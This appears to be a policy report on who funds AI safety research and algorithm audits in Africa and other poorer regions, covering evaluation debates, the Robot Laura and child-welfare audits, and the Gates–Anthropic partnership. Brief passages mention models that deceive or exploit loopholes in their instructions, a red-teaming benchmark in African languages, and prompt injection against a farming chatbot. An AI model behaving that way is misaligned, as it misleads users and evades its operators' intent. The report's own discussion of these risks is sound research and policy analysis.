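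The same two agencies, with the philanthropic organisation Community Jameel and Google.org, also put more than 5 million Canadian dollars into the AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact. The alliance will study which AI tools work in poorer countries, and for whom. allAfrica's *A $3.7m Initiative Launches to Advance Ethical Ai in Africa and Asia* describes the alliance as part of a $7.5 million collaboration with Google.org, which means that a company that sells AI is helping to fund research into whether AI is beneficial.

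Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, is the most important of the funders worried about catastrophe. It recommended $294,000 for Cecil Abungu to organise a research fellowship for undergraduates from across English-speaking Africa. The fellowship was to focus on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority. According to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*, Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program, which trains African researchers in AI safety. The grant record is undated and doesn't mention ILINA.

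ILINA has also appealed for donations to pay its junior fellows $12,000 each. It wanted to match other fellowships on existential risk (risk to humanity's survival or long-term future). Its appeal on Manifund, a site where donors pick projects, is titled *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* and lists $79,950 still to raise.

AI Safety South Africa, which trains researchers and runs fellowships, has several funders. Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* (2025) lists $117,000 from Open Philanthropy for general costs and $134,000 from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, for research on how to evaluate models reliably. For a fellowship in Cape Town from January to April 2026, the group also had $30,000 from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. The Cooperative AI Foundation had pledged $100,000 if the organisers could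 raise $35,000 more, though they expected the foundation to drop this condition.

Those five grants and pledges total $675,000. Ford Foundation's *Core support to Building Trust, Safety and Inclusion in Governance* (2025) records a grant more than four times as large, $3 million over two years, to the Institute of Public Finance Kenya. It funds a much broader programme about governance "amid rapid technological change", which may involve little AI research. Gates Foundation's *Qhala Trust* (2026) records a much smaller grant of $50,000 to a Nairobi organisation for one month's work on national coordination and partnerships for responsible AI.

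Groups without a major funder operate on very little money. A volunteer group taught AI safety to 40 people from six East African countries in 2025, and 22 of them finished the course. Kyalo's *AI Safety East Africa (AISEA)* reports that the group had raised nothing with 29 days left in its appeal for $5,000. *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that AI safety work in Africa has almost no funding and that the people doing it could be counted on two hands. Both claims depend on what counts as AI safety, which researchers disagree about.

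### The case that safety testing looks in the wrong place

Orembo (2026) argues in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* that international safety work increasingly measures model risks and overlooks deployment risks. She wrote it after the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, where a Pakistani delegate complained that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards.

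Orembo accepts that it's worth testing whether a model can deceive people or help with biological weapons. But many of the harms she sees in Africa are more ordinary, such as a credit-scoring system that shuts informal workers out of borrowing or an automated welfare system that offers no appeal. A model could pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still cause these harms, because they depend on the institution using it and on what recourse the people affected have.

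Her argument also applies to the remedies. She says the usual proposals for AI safety assume working institutions. A transparency report, for example, protects people only if journalists read it, regulators act on it and courts enforce the law. A company that publishes the same report in a country where none of that happens reliably meets the same standard without protecting anyone.

The UN's scientific panel on AI gave her some evidence in its preliminary report, presented in Geneva. The panel found that AI systems are least predictable in settings with few resources, and it described machine translations that mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides. The translation error is probably her best example, because a safety institute could already test for it. The credit-scoring example is less persuasive as a criticism of safety institutes. A lender may use fairly simple software, and a banking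 or data-protection regulator would be better placed to investigate it than a laboratory that specialises in advanced models.

The international agenda is also somewhat broader than Orembo suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers labour markets, human autonomy and the concentration of power as well as dangerous capabilities. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, links safety in the Global South to inclusion and fair access to compute. Orembo's argument is stronger when applied to what gets tested than to what gets discussed, because discussing inclusion in an international report doesn't establish whether a model gives safe medical advice in Hausa.

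Orembo works for Research ICT Africa, a policy research organisation, and sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy. She discloses both posts in her essay, but not who funds her employer.

### The case for preparing for advanced AI

Iluobe and Selvan, whose ratings of African strategies appeared earlier, worry instead that African governments pay too little attention to long-term risks from advanced AI, such as weaker democratic oversight or systems with the wrong goals. These risks will reach African countries anyway. No parliament can manage them alone, and they would be hard to reverse. Governments that wait until the damage is visible will probably find that others have already written the rules. Waiting also does harm now, because dependence on foreign technology is already growing.

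It's still fair to ask what a ministry in Lusaka could do about a misaligned model in California. ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* invites research on how governments in the Global South could push AI development towards safety, which suggests that people sympathetic to the argument haven't settled this question. It also invites research on how to make those governments "more concerned about the existential risks that highly capable AI could pose". With this second topic, ILINA is openly setting an agenda, and it assumes that the governments aren't concerned enough now.

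Another ILINA Program list, *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)*, puts more emphasis on African evidence. It includes work that turns evaluation results and data on AI's effects in African countries into advice for policymakers there, though the purpose is still to align policy with "AI safety objectives".

Iluobe and Selvan thank attendees of a 2026 effective altruism conference in London for inspiring further thoughts, and ILINA's coordinator has received money from the movement's best-known funder. These ties help explain how they came to the subject, but have no bearing on whether harm from a dangerous model would spread across borders.

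### What Ireri and colleagues say does not transfer

*Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model can pass safety tests in a rich country and still cause a disaster in a poorer one, a problem it calls the portability gap. The paper offers a way to find such risks and reasons from past disasters, but it reports no new model tests.

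Ireri and colleagues think an AI hazard, like malaria, causes harm only when it reaches people or systems (exposure) and meets a weakness in them (vulnerability). In 1955, the World Health Organization (WHO) launched a global malaria eradication programme that used much the same spraying strategy nearly everywhere. It worked in many regions but failed in Africa, where the hazard was the same but health systems were weak and more people were exposed. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, and the region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, against the 4.45 that WHO considers necessary for universal coverage. A safeguard that depends on a person stopping an AI agent that has gone wrong may fail when the internet connection drops.

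The paper also changes the definition of a catastrophe. Anthropic and OpenAI set their thresholds at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A loss of $200 billion would be about 6% of Britain's annual output but about 150% of Kenya's, so a disaster could ruin Kenya and still fall far below the companies' threshold. Ireri and colleagues propose an economic threshold of 5% of a country's GDP instead. On their figures, that would be roughly $180 billion for Britain, $6.5 billion for Kenya and $40 million for São Tomé and Príncipe. The change would barely affect tests designed with Britain in mind but would bring many more African scenarios into consideration. The researchers keep the death threshold at thousands, but also count hundreds of deaths if they occur within weeks.

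To find scenarios worth testing, the paper adapts several methods of threat modelling, which means working out in advance how a disaster could happen. Researchers with little money can compare AI with earlier disasters in the region or write out several plausible futures. For places with weak regulators, the paper recommends a more demanding method from safety engineering for finding points where people, machines and institutions could lose control. In conflict zones, evaluators could test whether a model will write incitement aimed at local ethnic divisions.

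Where technical expertise is scarce, Western AI specialists would estimate what future models could do, and African specialists in health, biosecurity and conflict would estimate the local consequences. This is practical, and better than asking Western engineers to estimate both. But people outside the continent would still forecast which capabilities matter, and the local specialists would be assessing dangers that others had selected.

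Ireri and colleagues argue that misalignment, where a model doesn't do what people intended, is not a distinctively African problem, which might disappoint a funder looking for one. Training methods and model designs are the same everywhere, so a model that exploits a loophole in its instructions will do so in any country. African data do differ, but they argue that unfamiliar data reveal general failures rather than create a new kind. This argument treats every region's data as a sample from one human distribution, an assumption that rules out a distinct threat in any region from the start. Their practical advice is still sound, because African languages and conditions can expose faults that tests elsewhere miss, and fixing those faults would help everyone.

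### Slow harms and sudden ones

Ireri and colleagues agree with Orembo that a safety result from California may mean little in Kampala, but they disagree with her about which harms should count. Ireri and colleagues call a risk severe only if advanced AI is necessary for the harm and the harm comes suddenly. They would class a thousand deaths spread over a decade as a "societal impact". Most of Orembo's examples are slower harms like this, and she argues that they can be existential for the people affected. A credit system that excluded informal workers for ten years could cost an economy more than 5% of GDP and still not count as a severe risk under Ireri and colleagues' definition.

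Ireri and colleagues argue, reasonably, that slow harms need different methods and that limited resources should go where the danger is greatest. But their definition, made for Africa in a paper led by African organisations, leaves out much of what Orembo wants tested, so the dispute is not simply between Africans and foreigners.

Language failures are the most obvious common ground. *Epistemic exclusion of the Hausa language in AI safety*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that the lack of safeguards in Hausa is an immediate problem for people using AI now and a long-term one for rules written without Hausa speakers. Testing for missing safeguards doesn't require deciding which problem matters more. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, has supported a project of this kind, in which 320 participants tried to provoke unsafe answers from language models. They produced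 4,216 verified tests in African languages, mixed languages and multilingual prompts, according to GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*.

### Do the topics follow the funder?

Seven pieces of work with known outside support give a rough answer.

| Work | Outside funder | Main risks or questions |
|---|---|---|
| African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security | IDRC, FCDO | Gender-based violence, disinformation, failures in African languages |
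| AI Evidence Alliance | IDRC, FCDO, Community Jameel, Google.org | Which AI tools work, and who benefits |
| Paper by Ireri and colleagues | IDRC, FCDO (for one of nine authors) | Sudden mass harm from advanced AI |
| Abungu's undergraduate fellowship | Open Philanthropy | Effective altruism and longtermism |
| AI Safety South Africa's evaluation research | UK AISI | How to test models reliably |
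| Cooperative AI Research Fellowship | Cooperative AI Foundation, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Failures among interacting AI systems, gradual loss of human influence |
| African Trust & Safety benchmark | GSMA | Unsafe answers in African languages |

The research topics mostly match the funders' interests. The aid agencies support work on current harms and usefulness, the funders concerned with catastrophic risks support work on advanced AI, and the phone companies' association supports language tests. The pattern holds even within the British government, where FCDO helps to pay for the Hub while AISI pays for the study of evaluation methods. The University of Cape Town's *Research & Innovation Focus* lists ethnographic studies of AI-related gender-based violence and tools for detecting disinformation among the Hub's work.

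The paper by Ireri and colleagues is the exception, because it is about catastrophic harm from advanced AI. IDRC and FCDO supported the contribution of Jonathan Shock, who leads the University of Cape Town's AI initiative and is one of the Hub's two principal investigators. The Hub also plans to teach technical AI safety. So these agencies seem to tolerate, and perhaps want, some work outside their usual interests.

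The fellowship in Cape Town is the clearest case of a funder choosing the subject. Its organisers said fellows would work on topics that fit the Cooperative AI Foundation's research objectives, though a "wildcard track" allowed other topics if a funder supported them. Their goals included shaping the African AI safety research agenda, and they hoped to inform the Hub's research direction. This is clear evidence that they intended to influence research, but it doesn't show that the Hub changed anything as a result.

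The other projects' topics could match their funders' interests because the funders chose researchers who already worked on those topics. Abungu's recent research, according to LawAI, includes the role of Global South countries in governing catastrophic AI risks, so a funder interested in such risks would naturally pick him. A better test of funders' influence would be whether researchers who changed funders also changed subjects.

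This is hard because the field is so small. Shock and Abungu co-wrote the paper with Ireri, and they also co-wrote an earlier agenda for African AI safety. Shock was also an affiliate of the Cape Town fellowship and commented on Iluobe and Selvan's essay. Researchers like these may carry ideas between funders that otherwise have little contact, or a few people may end up determining what both kinds of funder hear about Africa.

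The earlier agenda, by Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), has 25 authors, already more than the forum post's estimate of ten at most. They include people from the Global Center on AI Governance, the University of Cape Town and Research ICT Africa, as well as Matthew Smith of IDRC. An employee of the main public funder therefore helped to write the agenda for a field that his agency pays for. This is closer involvement than funding alone, although the by-line doesn't show what Smith, as one of 25 authors, contributed.

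The agenda gives considerable attention to harms that have already occurred. Iluobe and Selvan cite it on the altered audio clips and automated accounts that inflamed ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 elections, and on attempts to influence Ghana's presidential election with generative AI. So the agenda doesn't seem to copy the priorities of funders focused on catastrophic risk, even though Abungu co-wrote it.

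Orembo complains that model risk dominates international testing, but it doesn't dominate the funding identified in Africa. The $675,000 in grants and pledges from catastrophe funders and AISI is much less than the aid agencies and their partners put into the Evidence Alliance alone. That comparison makes the aid agencies look better than it should, because finding out whether an AI tool works is a different job from finding out whom it harms. Most of these grants also don't pay for audits of systems already in use.

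British officials opening the Hub used language much closer to hers. ITWeb's *UCT opens African hub to lead AI safety debates* (2025) quotes Emily Middleton of the British technology department on the digital divide, gender-based violence and training data that doesn't represent Africa. At the same event, Okolo criticised Western-centred approaches to AI safety and called for multilingual evaluation and public participation in governance. Five months later she appeared as a co-author on the paper on catastrophic risk, which suggests she saw no contradiction between the two.

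### Kenya's seat, and proposals for an African institute

AI safety institutes test advanced models and study their risks, and some governments have linked theirs in an international network. Kenya is one of very few countries in the Global South that take part. Taking part lets Kenyan officials argue about what the institutes test and suggest other tests, such as ones in Swahili. Orembo thinks countries outside the network lose that influence and the chance to evaluate foreign systems.

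Kenya's seat doesn't guarantee access to a model. The institutes get access through voluntary arrangements with the companies, and a company that lets Britain test an unreleased model doesn't have to let Kenya test it. Membership also doesn't provide the specialists and compute that testing requires. Orembo says Kenya still needs the capacity to evaluate imported advanced systems, contribute benchmarks and carry out independent tests. Kenya's separate agreement with Anthropic on evaluation also suggests that it lacks this capacity. Kenya would also need a law to keep an unsafe system off its market.

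Kenya has one domestic instrument, a regulatory sandbox at its Communications Authority, where officials can supervise new AI applications. The sandbox may help more with deployment risks than the network does, because it covers applications and the people who run them.

In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun and colleagues propose building on Kenya's involvement by creating an AI safety institute for the whole continent. It would test locally developed models, research the region's risks, develop policies to reduce them, and try to secure enough compute to evaluate advanced models from elsewhere. Orembo also proposes a regional institute, run through the African Union, because 54 countries can't each build a sophisticated laboratory. She would include civil-society groups, which often hear about harms before officials do.

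Orembo doesn't say who would pay for the institute. If the African Union couldn't, the obvious candidates would be the agencies that already fund the Hub, and the institute would then need some protection from funders' influence over its choice of topics.

In October 2026, Eswatini's standards authority, ESWASA, and AICE Africa, which provides expertise in AI governance, launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence, according to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre*. ESWASA provides leadership and knowledge of standards, and AICE Africa technical work and training. The article names no foreign donor and doesn't give the source of the centre's funding. The centre aims partly to reduce dependence on outside assessments, according to Omelo's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*.

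The centre will start by modernising ESWASA itself with an AI platform to handle standards, certification and inspections. A laboratory to test systems against African languages, data and infrastructure is still only a proposal. The centre also plans to use two international standards, one on how organisations manage AI and one on how they handle its risks. These should help an auditor question a hospital about its procedures, but they don't replace testing the model it has bought.

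Certification may follow if the partners can develop validated methods, train qualified staff and arrange accreditation. They would also need to decide who certifies any system that AICE Africa helped build.

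## Audits of public algorithms that took place only because a funder paid

A centre that plans to certify AI systems will have few earlier examples to learn from. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, writing for the charitable arm of the auditing firm Eticas, looked for independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than twenty published ones from the past decade, although researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. Eticas's own audits and assessments in these regions all took place because a development bank, an aid agency or a UN programme chose to pay for them.

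### Counting the audits

Galdon Clavell and Magaard define an audit as a structured, independent examination of one system, in use or close to it, that looks at training data, behaviour or effects and produces written findings. They searched for second-party audits, which outsiders do under contract, and third-party audits, which outsiders do without one. They left out investigative journalism, advocacy, surveys of policy and reports on a country's readiness for AI. They mention a study of a Colombian welfare classification, whose author had no access to the system's data or code, but don't class it as an audit. They treat the work of GobLab, a Chilean university laboratory that assessed more than a dozen government models, the same way because it published only case summaries.

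The total is hard to reproduce. The paper names six published audits, three in Latin America and three in India, and the Indian ones tested commercial face- and speech-recognition services rather than government systems. Adding the Chilean and Colombian work brings the total to about twenty, and adding Eticas's own thirteen assessments with GIZ brings it to more than thirty. The paper doesn't explain its search method or which languages it covered, so it may have missed some audits. But even a generous recount would be tiny compared with the number of systems in use, and the paper reports finding no fully published audit of a deployed system in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

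Lack of access can prevent an audit even when money is available. Amnesty International, which has ample resources, tried to audit a system that matches welfare records in the Indian state of Telangana but couldn't get access. It published its method and its human-rights findings instead.

### Robot Laura: a published audit

In December 2021 the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) published Eticas's audit of Robot Laura, software that warns Brazilian hospital staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate. On its web page *LAURA*, the bank lists the system as a pilot, calls it a platform for saving lives and says it was named after a premature baby who died after developing sepsis. By 2021 the software had analysed 8.6 million consultations in 40 clinics and hospitals. It uses five sets of vital signs taken over 24 hours, plus details such as age, sex and length of stay, to estimate the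 chance that a patient will die in hospital. Each hospital decides how high the estimate must be to trigger an alert.

Eticas interviewed the company's staff, reviewed earlier research and checked how the system handled personal data. Its main test used 2,874 patient records that Laura's team supplied from one hospital in southern Brazil (IDB, *Robô Laura*, 2021). Eticas and the bank had agreed to limit the bias tests to sex and age, and the pandemic restricted fieldwork. The report cites American research on a health algorithm that underestimated how ill black patients were, but the auditors couldn't look for the same problem in Brazil because the records contained nothing on race or income.

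They found that Laura predicted far more deaths than occurred. It expected 31.2% of the men to die, against 17.4% who did, and 26.2% of the women, against 12.3%. The auditors thought this might be deliberate, since a cautious system misses fewer patients in danger, and Laura missed only 5% to 6% of deaths. About half of its alerts were false alarms. The results varied by group:

| Patients | Deaths | Deaths missed | Alerts | False alarms |
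|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men 18–39 | 20 | 1 | 28 | 9 |
| Women 18–39 | 12 | 1 | 28 | 17 |
| Men 40–59 | 60 | 2 | 102 | 44 |
| Women 40–59 | 52 | 4 | 114 | 66 |
| Men 60 and over | 155 | 9 | 290 | 144 |
| Women 60 and over | 122 | 6 | 256 | 140 |

The auditors concluded that Laura predicts less well for women aged 18 to 39, and recommended warning hospital staff that it underestimates their risk. The conclusion is reasonable, because only 11 of the 28 alerts for these women were right, compared with 19 of 28 for men of the same age. The case for the warning is much weaker. Laura predicted death for 12.9% of the young women and 5.5% died, which suggests that it overestimates their risk. The evidence for underestimation is that it missed 8.3% of deaths among young women and 5% among young men, but each figure represents a single death. The warning might lead staff to worry about underestimated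 risk when overestimated risk is the more common error.

Because the bank published the counts, outsiders can spot this weakness and check the auditors as well as the software. Later projects can also use the audit, which is one of the resources in the toolkit that IDB (2022) offers. The bank deserves some credit for publishing criticism of its own pilot, though the criticism was fairly mild.

### A child-welfare audit that nobody released

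The other audit concerned a system that scores 3.9 million children in a Latin American country on their risk of suffering a violation of their rights. Local childhood offices in pilot areas receive monthly lists of children to prioritise. The international institution that had funded the system prompted the audit. Eticas carried it out for the ministry responsible for social and family policy, with broad access to data under a confidentiality agreement, and delivered the report in March 2020.

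The institutions that commissioned the audit never published it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, who are still bound by confidentiality, name neither the country nor the funder. They call the audit "suppressed", but don't explain why it stayed private or whether the ministry, the funder or both decided this. The report arrived as the pandemic was beginning, which could explain a delay of months but not of six years.

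According to their anonymised summary, users are told that the model estimates a child's vulnerability, but it actually estimates how likely the authorities are to separate the child from the family. The developers had tried five possible outcomes and chose the one the model could predict best. Many children suffer serious abuse without being separated from their families, and the model learns nothing from those cases. It picks out children who resemble those separated in the past.

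The advertised accuracy was also misleading. The developers reported an "area under the curve" of 0.94, which means that the model gives a randomly chosen child who was later separated a higher score than a randomly chosen child who wasn't 94% of the time. That doesn't show how many of the separated children the system finds when it flags the top 5% of scores. The auditors calculated that it found 73% of them. About 3 in every 1,000 children were later separated, so for every 1,000 children, the system would produce 50 alerts, and only about two would concern a child who was later separated.

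The developers had left indigenous status out of the model, but indigenous children still received higher scores than others. Children with a relative who had passed through the child protection agency were almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction, and scores rose as parents' education and local income fell. The auditors started with a view, since Eticas had publicly warned when the government announced the system that it would work as a poverty detector. They may have been right, but outsiders cannot check their tables, whereas they can with Laura. The audit also showed that the system scored 16- and 17-year-olds, whom the developers had excluded from its training and testing.

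This description closely matches Chile's Child Alert System, the subject of *AI and Inclusion*, a study by the Latin American digital-rights organisation Derechos Digitales. That system also has data on 3.9 million children, uses 280 variables, has family separation as its main target and was trained without 16- or 17-year-olds. This strongly suggests, but does not confirm, that the two are the same system. If they are, part of what the unreleased audit covered was already available, because a request under Chile's transparency law had produced the developers' own report.

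In that report, the developers explain that they left out older teenagers because they needed two years of follow-up before a child turned 18, and they assumed that 16- and 17-year-olds face much the same risks as 14- and 15-year-olds. They also argue that bias against poorer families was less worrying here because a high score leads only to an offer of voluntary help. Derechos Digitales points out that they didn't publish a false-positive rate, which families would need to judge that argument. A transparency law can reveal some of what a funder doesn't publish, though in this case it produced the developers' account and not the auditors'. Valderrama, whose study made the developers' account public, acknowledges support from Canada's IDRC in the Spanish edition, *Sistema Alerta Niñez y la predicción del riesgo de vulneración de derechos*.

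### Thirteen lighter assessments with GIZ

In lower-income countries, which do not include Brazil or Chile, the nearest thing to an audit record is the thirteen assessments that Eticas carried out with GIZ's FAIR Forward programme between 2022 and 2026. The systems assessed included landslide warnings in Rwanda, detection of cashew disease in Ghana, a chatbot for government services in Kenya and estimates of coffee yields in Uganda.

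Eticas began each assessment with a survey and scoping calls, then examined the project with its developers and local specialists and wrote a report on the risks and possible fixes. Most of the systems were at an early stage, so changes were easy to make. Eticas recommended that the Ugandan coffee project improve the gender balance of its training data and remove farmers' identities before releasing any data. A service that gives farming advice in Kenya and India had good checks on its answers, but no structured defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text to make a chatbot misbehave. It also had no plan for AI incidents, and it was unclear which of the several organisations involved would be responsible for bad advice.

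Galdon Clavell and Magaard choose not to call these assessments audits, because Eticas adapted its method to suit GIZ's programme instead of using its full protocol. GIZ's support for all the projects helped persuade developers to share their code and data, but its portfolio also determined which systems Eticas examined. None of the thirteen systems scores people for welfare, credit or policing, the uses that most worry critics such as Orembo.

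The main publication from this work is a method guide with worked examples, which other evaluators can reuse. Developers who follow every recommendation get no certificate and no advantage in winning contracts, so fixes depend on their goodwill.

### What the funder decides

The funders in these cases decided whether a system was audited at all, because no law required any of Eticas's work. They also affected how closely the auditors looked, by agreeing to test Laura only for sex and age or by asking for a light assessment. Eticas admits that funding conditions sometimes kept it from using a consistent method. The institutions that commissioned the audits decided what the public saw. Eticas has completed three full audits in these regions, and two remain unreleased. The second unreleased audit examined a national system that matched job seekers to vacancies and had more than 25,000 people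 registered.

The audit of Laura was limited, but without the bank there would probably have been no audit at all, so the bank's influence in this case may well have served the public.

Systems can also be examined through court orders or by reconstructing their published methods. Civil-society groups in Buenos Aires went to court over a facial-recognition system meant to find fugitives, and court-ordered examinations revealed searches on more than 15,000 people who weren't on the fugitive list. The court declared the system unconstitutional. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires reconstructed the published method of a model that predicts teenage pregnancy in the Argentine province of Salta, and used it to audit the model. These routes depend on a court willing to order access or a developer who has published enough detail for a reconstruction.

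### Five conditions for funders

Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to turn occasional audits into a rule. They propose five conditions for any grant, loan or contract that pays for an AI system:

- The recipient must accept independent evaluation from design through to use, in proportion to the system's power over people, and the project's own budget must cover it.
- Evaluators must examine effects on people rather than only the model, with help from communities and local experts.
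- The funder must include AI risk in its existing vetting and impact evaluations.
- The contract must guarantee publication before anyone knows the findings.
- The funder must spend on open tools and data that don't depend on one company's model.

The fourth condition would have dealt directly with the child-welfare report. But a ministry that knows the results will become public may refuse an audit, or may look for a lender that doesn't require one. The first condition leaves open who chooses the evaluator. If the project's budget funds the evaluation, the operator could select and pay its own evaluator.

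The fifth condition is partly a response to newer partnerships, such as the one between Anthropic and the Gates Foundation, that may tie many services to one company's model.

Some evidence suggests that such conditions can work. After medical journals made registration a condition for publishing clinical trials in 2005, registrations on the main American database tripled within two years. Among large publicly funded heart trials, the share reporting positive results fell from 57% before mandatory registration to 8% after it, although the later trials may also have tested different treatments. A New York City law requiring bias audits of hiring algorithms was less successful, with fewer than 5% of the employers covered publishing one. Funders might do better than the city because they can withhold the next payment.

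The proposal is more urgent if, as Galdon Clavell and Magaard say, no major funder already requires independent evaluation. They sometimes qualify this claim with "to our knowledge". They estimate that roughly a dozen institutions provide most of the $350 million to $600 million spent each year on AI for development, but they don't list the institutions or quote their grant agreements. The claim is plausible, but a single grant agreement from a major funder that required independent evaluation would disprove it.

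The IDB comes closest to an exception. Eticas designed an ethics screening in 2020, which the bank adopted as a standing internal tool, and the bank later produced its own guide, *Algorithmic Audit for Decision-Making or Decision Support Systems*. *QuantilAI*, an entry on the Early Warning System site, which tracks development-bank projects, lists an active IDB project on algorithmic auditing in Colombia. But a bank that screens its own projects isn't an independent evaluator, and paying for some audits is not the same as requiring them.

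Galdon Clavell and Magaard also say that the World Bank's Environmental and Social Framework, its rules for protecting people and nature from the projects it finances, never refers to AI. This is plausible, since the Bank adopted the framework in 2016. The framework could still cover AI, because a general duty to assess harm to vulnerable people could apply to a welfare algorithm as well as to a dam. But such a duty probably won't make anyone measure how many children a model misses.

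Early Warning System's *Evaluating AI interventions to reduce bias* notes that people harmed by an IDB-funded project can go to the bank's independent complaints body. But a parent can complain only after learning that a score exists.

Eticas would gain from a rule requiring evaluation. Its commercial arm sells audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, as the paper discloses. This is a reason for caution about claims that readers can't check, such as that audits are cheap, for which the auditors give no prices. It doesn't affect the counts in the Laura report, which anyone can recalculate.

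### Would the conditions be another form of outside control?

Foreign funders who impose a rule on a ministry are also setting its agenda. They would decide which systems are powerful enough to need evaluation, what counts as harm and what a government must publish about itself. A ministry might prefer to spend the money on nurses or a data-protection regulator, but if it needed the grant it would have little choice. Galdon Clavell and Magaard themselves warn poorer countries against copying the rules of richer ones, so they need to explain why the rule they propose is different.

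They answer that the skills and institutions must belong to the regions where the systems run. Otherwise, they concede, the conditions would bring back "Northern terms under a new name". They point to environmental assessment, where lending rules from the World Bank and private banks created a profession in developing countries that had none. AI evaluation could develop the same way, with local evaluators in the senior posts.

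This addresses who does the work better than who makes the rule. Timing is also a problem, because Britain alone had 524 firms selling AI assurance in 2024, and if funders introduced the conditions next year, much of the work would probably go to firms in rich countries. A funder would first have to pay for training and regional evaluators, or phase in the rule as evaluators became available.

GobLab in Chile shows that outside money can help build local skills. Its director arranged talks with the Inter-American Development Bank's innovation laboratory about funding a project on ethical algorithms, according to Índice Latam's *Ethical algorithms*. A later round of pilots in government agencies continued the work begun with the bank in 2020, according to Chile's finance ministry. But GobLab's university and the commercial arm of a New Zealand university jointly won the contract to build the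 Child Alert System, and GobLab's director was on the project team. Local evaluators can have conflicts of interest too, especially where few people have the relevant skills.

The best argument for the conditions is that requiring a government to disclose how a system treats people is different from telling it what policy to adopt. The families in the child-welfare system had no say in the scoring or in the decision to keep the audit private. Publishing the error rates would have given them and their parliament more to debate. The objection is therefore stronger when a ministry is defending its citizens' priorities than when it only wants to avoid embarrassment.

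Funders could reduce their own influence by requiring only that an evaluation be done and published, and letting a national or regional body choose the questions and the evaluator. This rule wouldn't cover systems that governments buy with their own money. Galdon Clavell and Magaard suggest that governments put the same conditions into their procurement contracts, which would cover those systems without any outsider imposing the rule.

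## The Gates Foundation and Anthropic partnership, and how compute differs from money

In May 2026 the Gates Foundation and Anthropic pledged $200 million over four years for health, education and "economic mobility", which covers both help for smallholder farmers and career guidance for Americans. Only part of the pledge is cash. Anthropic is giving prepaid usage credits, which recipients can use only on its Claude models, and its engineers' time.

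Very little of the partnership directly concerns AI oversight. But some of the governments that receive Claude may later have to regulate it, and Anthropic will help write the benchmarks, or standard tests, for judging whether AI works in clinics and schools.

### What each side is giving

According to Reuters' *Anthropic, Gates Foundation launch $200 million partnership for AI in health, education*, Anthropic's half of the commitment consists of staff support and credits, while the foundation supplies grants, programme design and expertise. "Half" suggests about $100 million each, but neither Reuters nor Anthropic's announcement gives a further breakdown. It's therefore unclear how much of Anthropic's share is credits and how much is staff time, whether the company counts the credits at list price, how long recipients have to use them, and whether the foundation counts its experts' time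 towards its half.

The largest part of the partnership is for health in low- and middle-income countries. Anthropic plans to help health ministries use data to deploy staff, manage supplies and detect outbreaks. Scientists will use Claude to look for vaccines and treatments, starting with polio, HPV (the virus that causes most cervical cancer) and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The partners are also developing apps for schools in sub-Saharan Africa and India that support basic reading and arithmetic. For farmers, Anthropic intends to improve Claude's knowledge of agriculture and publish data on local crops.

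India is the only lower-income country that Anthropic names, though it also mentions sub-Saharan Africa as a region. An unstated share of the support will stay in the United States. HLTH's *Anthropic Teams Up With Gates Foundation Amid Reported $30B Investment* (2026) reports that governments will receive funding, credits and technical support, but doesn't identify them. The two research institutes named are both American: the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, at the University of Washington. A member of parliament in Malawi couldn't tell from the announcement whether the country's health ministry is about to start using Claude.

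Anthropic's half comes to about $25 million a year. In October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Partnerships*, the company also committed $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission, a US federal programme for AI in science. That averages $50 million a year to support the work of one of the world's richest governments. The comparison is rough because the two commitments may mix cash, credits and staff time differently.

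### Benchmarks written by a developer

Anthropic plans benchmarks for health, education and farming. The health benchmarks should help researchers, developers and governments understand how AI systems perform on medical tasks. The education benchmarks will cover maths tutoring, college advising and curriculum design. The farming benchmarks will measure how well Anthropic's own models perform. The company says it will release the education and farming benchmarks as public goods.

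Public tests like these could greatly help a ministry choose between products. Leading speech-recognition systems have error rates below 6% in English but above 60% in Yoruba, according to figures from Bill Gates in Observer's *Bill Gates Is Spending $1 Billion to Keep A.I. From Widening the* (2026). A Nigerian hospital that knew this wouldn't buy an English-tested dictation system for Yoruba-speaking patients.

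But whoever writes a test also decides what counts as a failure. A farming benchmark may cover whether a model recognises a pest but not who compensates a farmer who followed bad advice. A company may also prefer tasks that its model does well, perhaps without noticing. Publishing a benchmark offers some protection, because outsiders can add questions and run it on rival models, but a test of Claude written by Anthropic still isn't an independent evaluation.

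Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for independent evaluation of Anthropic's and other companies' most advanced models. Anthropic's announcement with the Gates Foundation contains no similar promise for the tools that nurses, teachers and farmers will use. Separately, the foundation, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and Wellcome support locally led evaluations of health AI in low- and middle-income countries, according to the Gates Foundation's *AI for Equity*. Extending that programme to every tool in the Anthropic partnership would largely meet Galdon Clavell and Magaard's demand that funders require independent evaluation.

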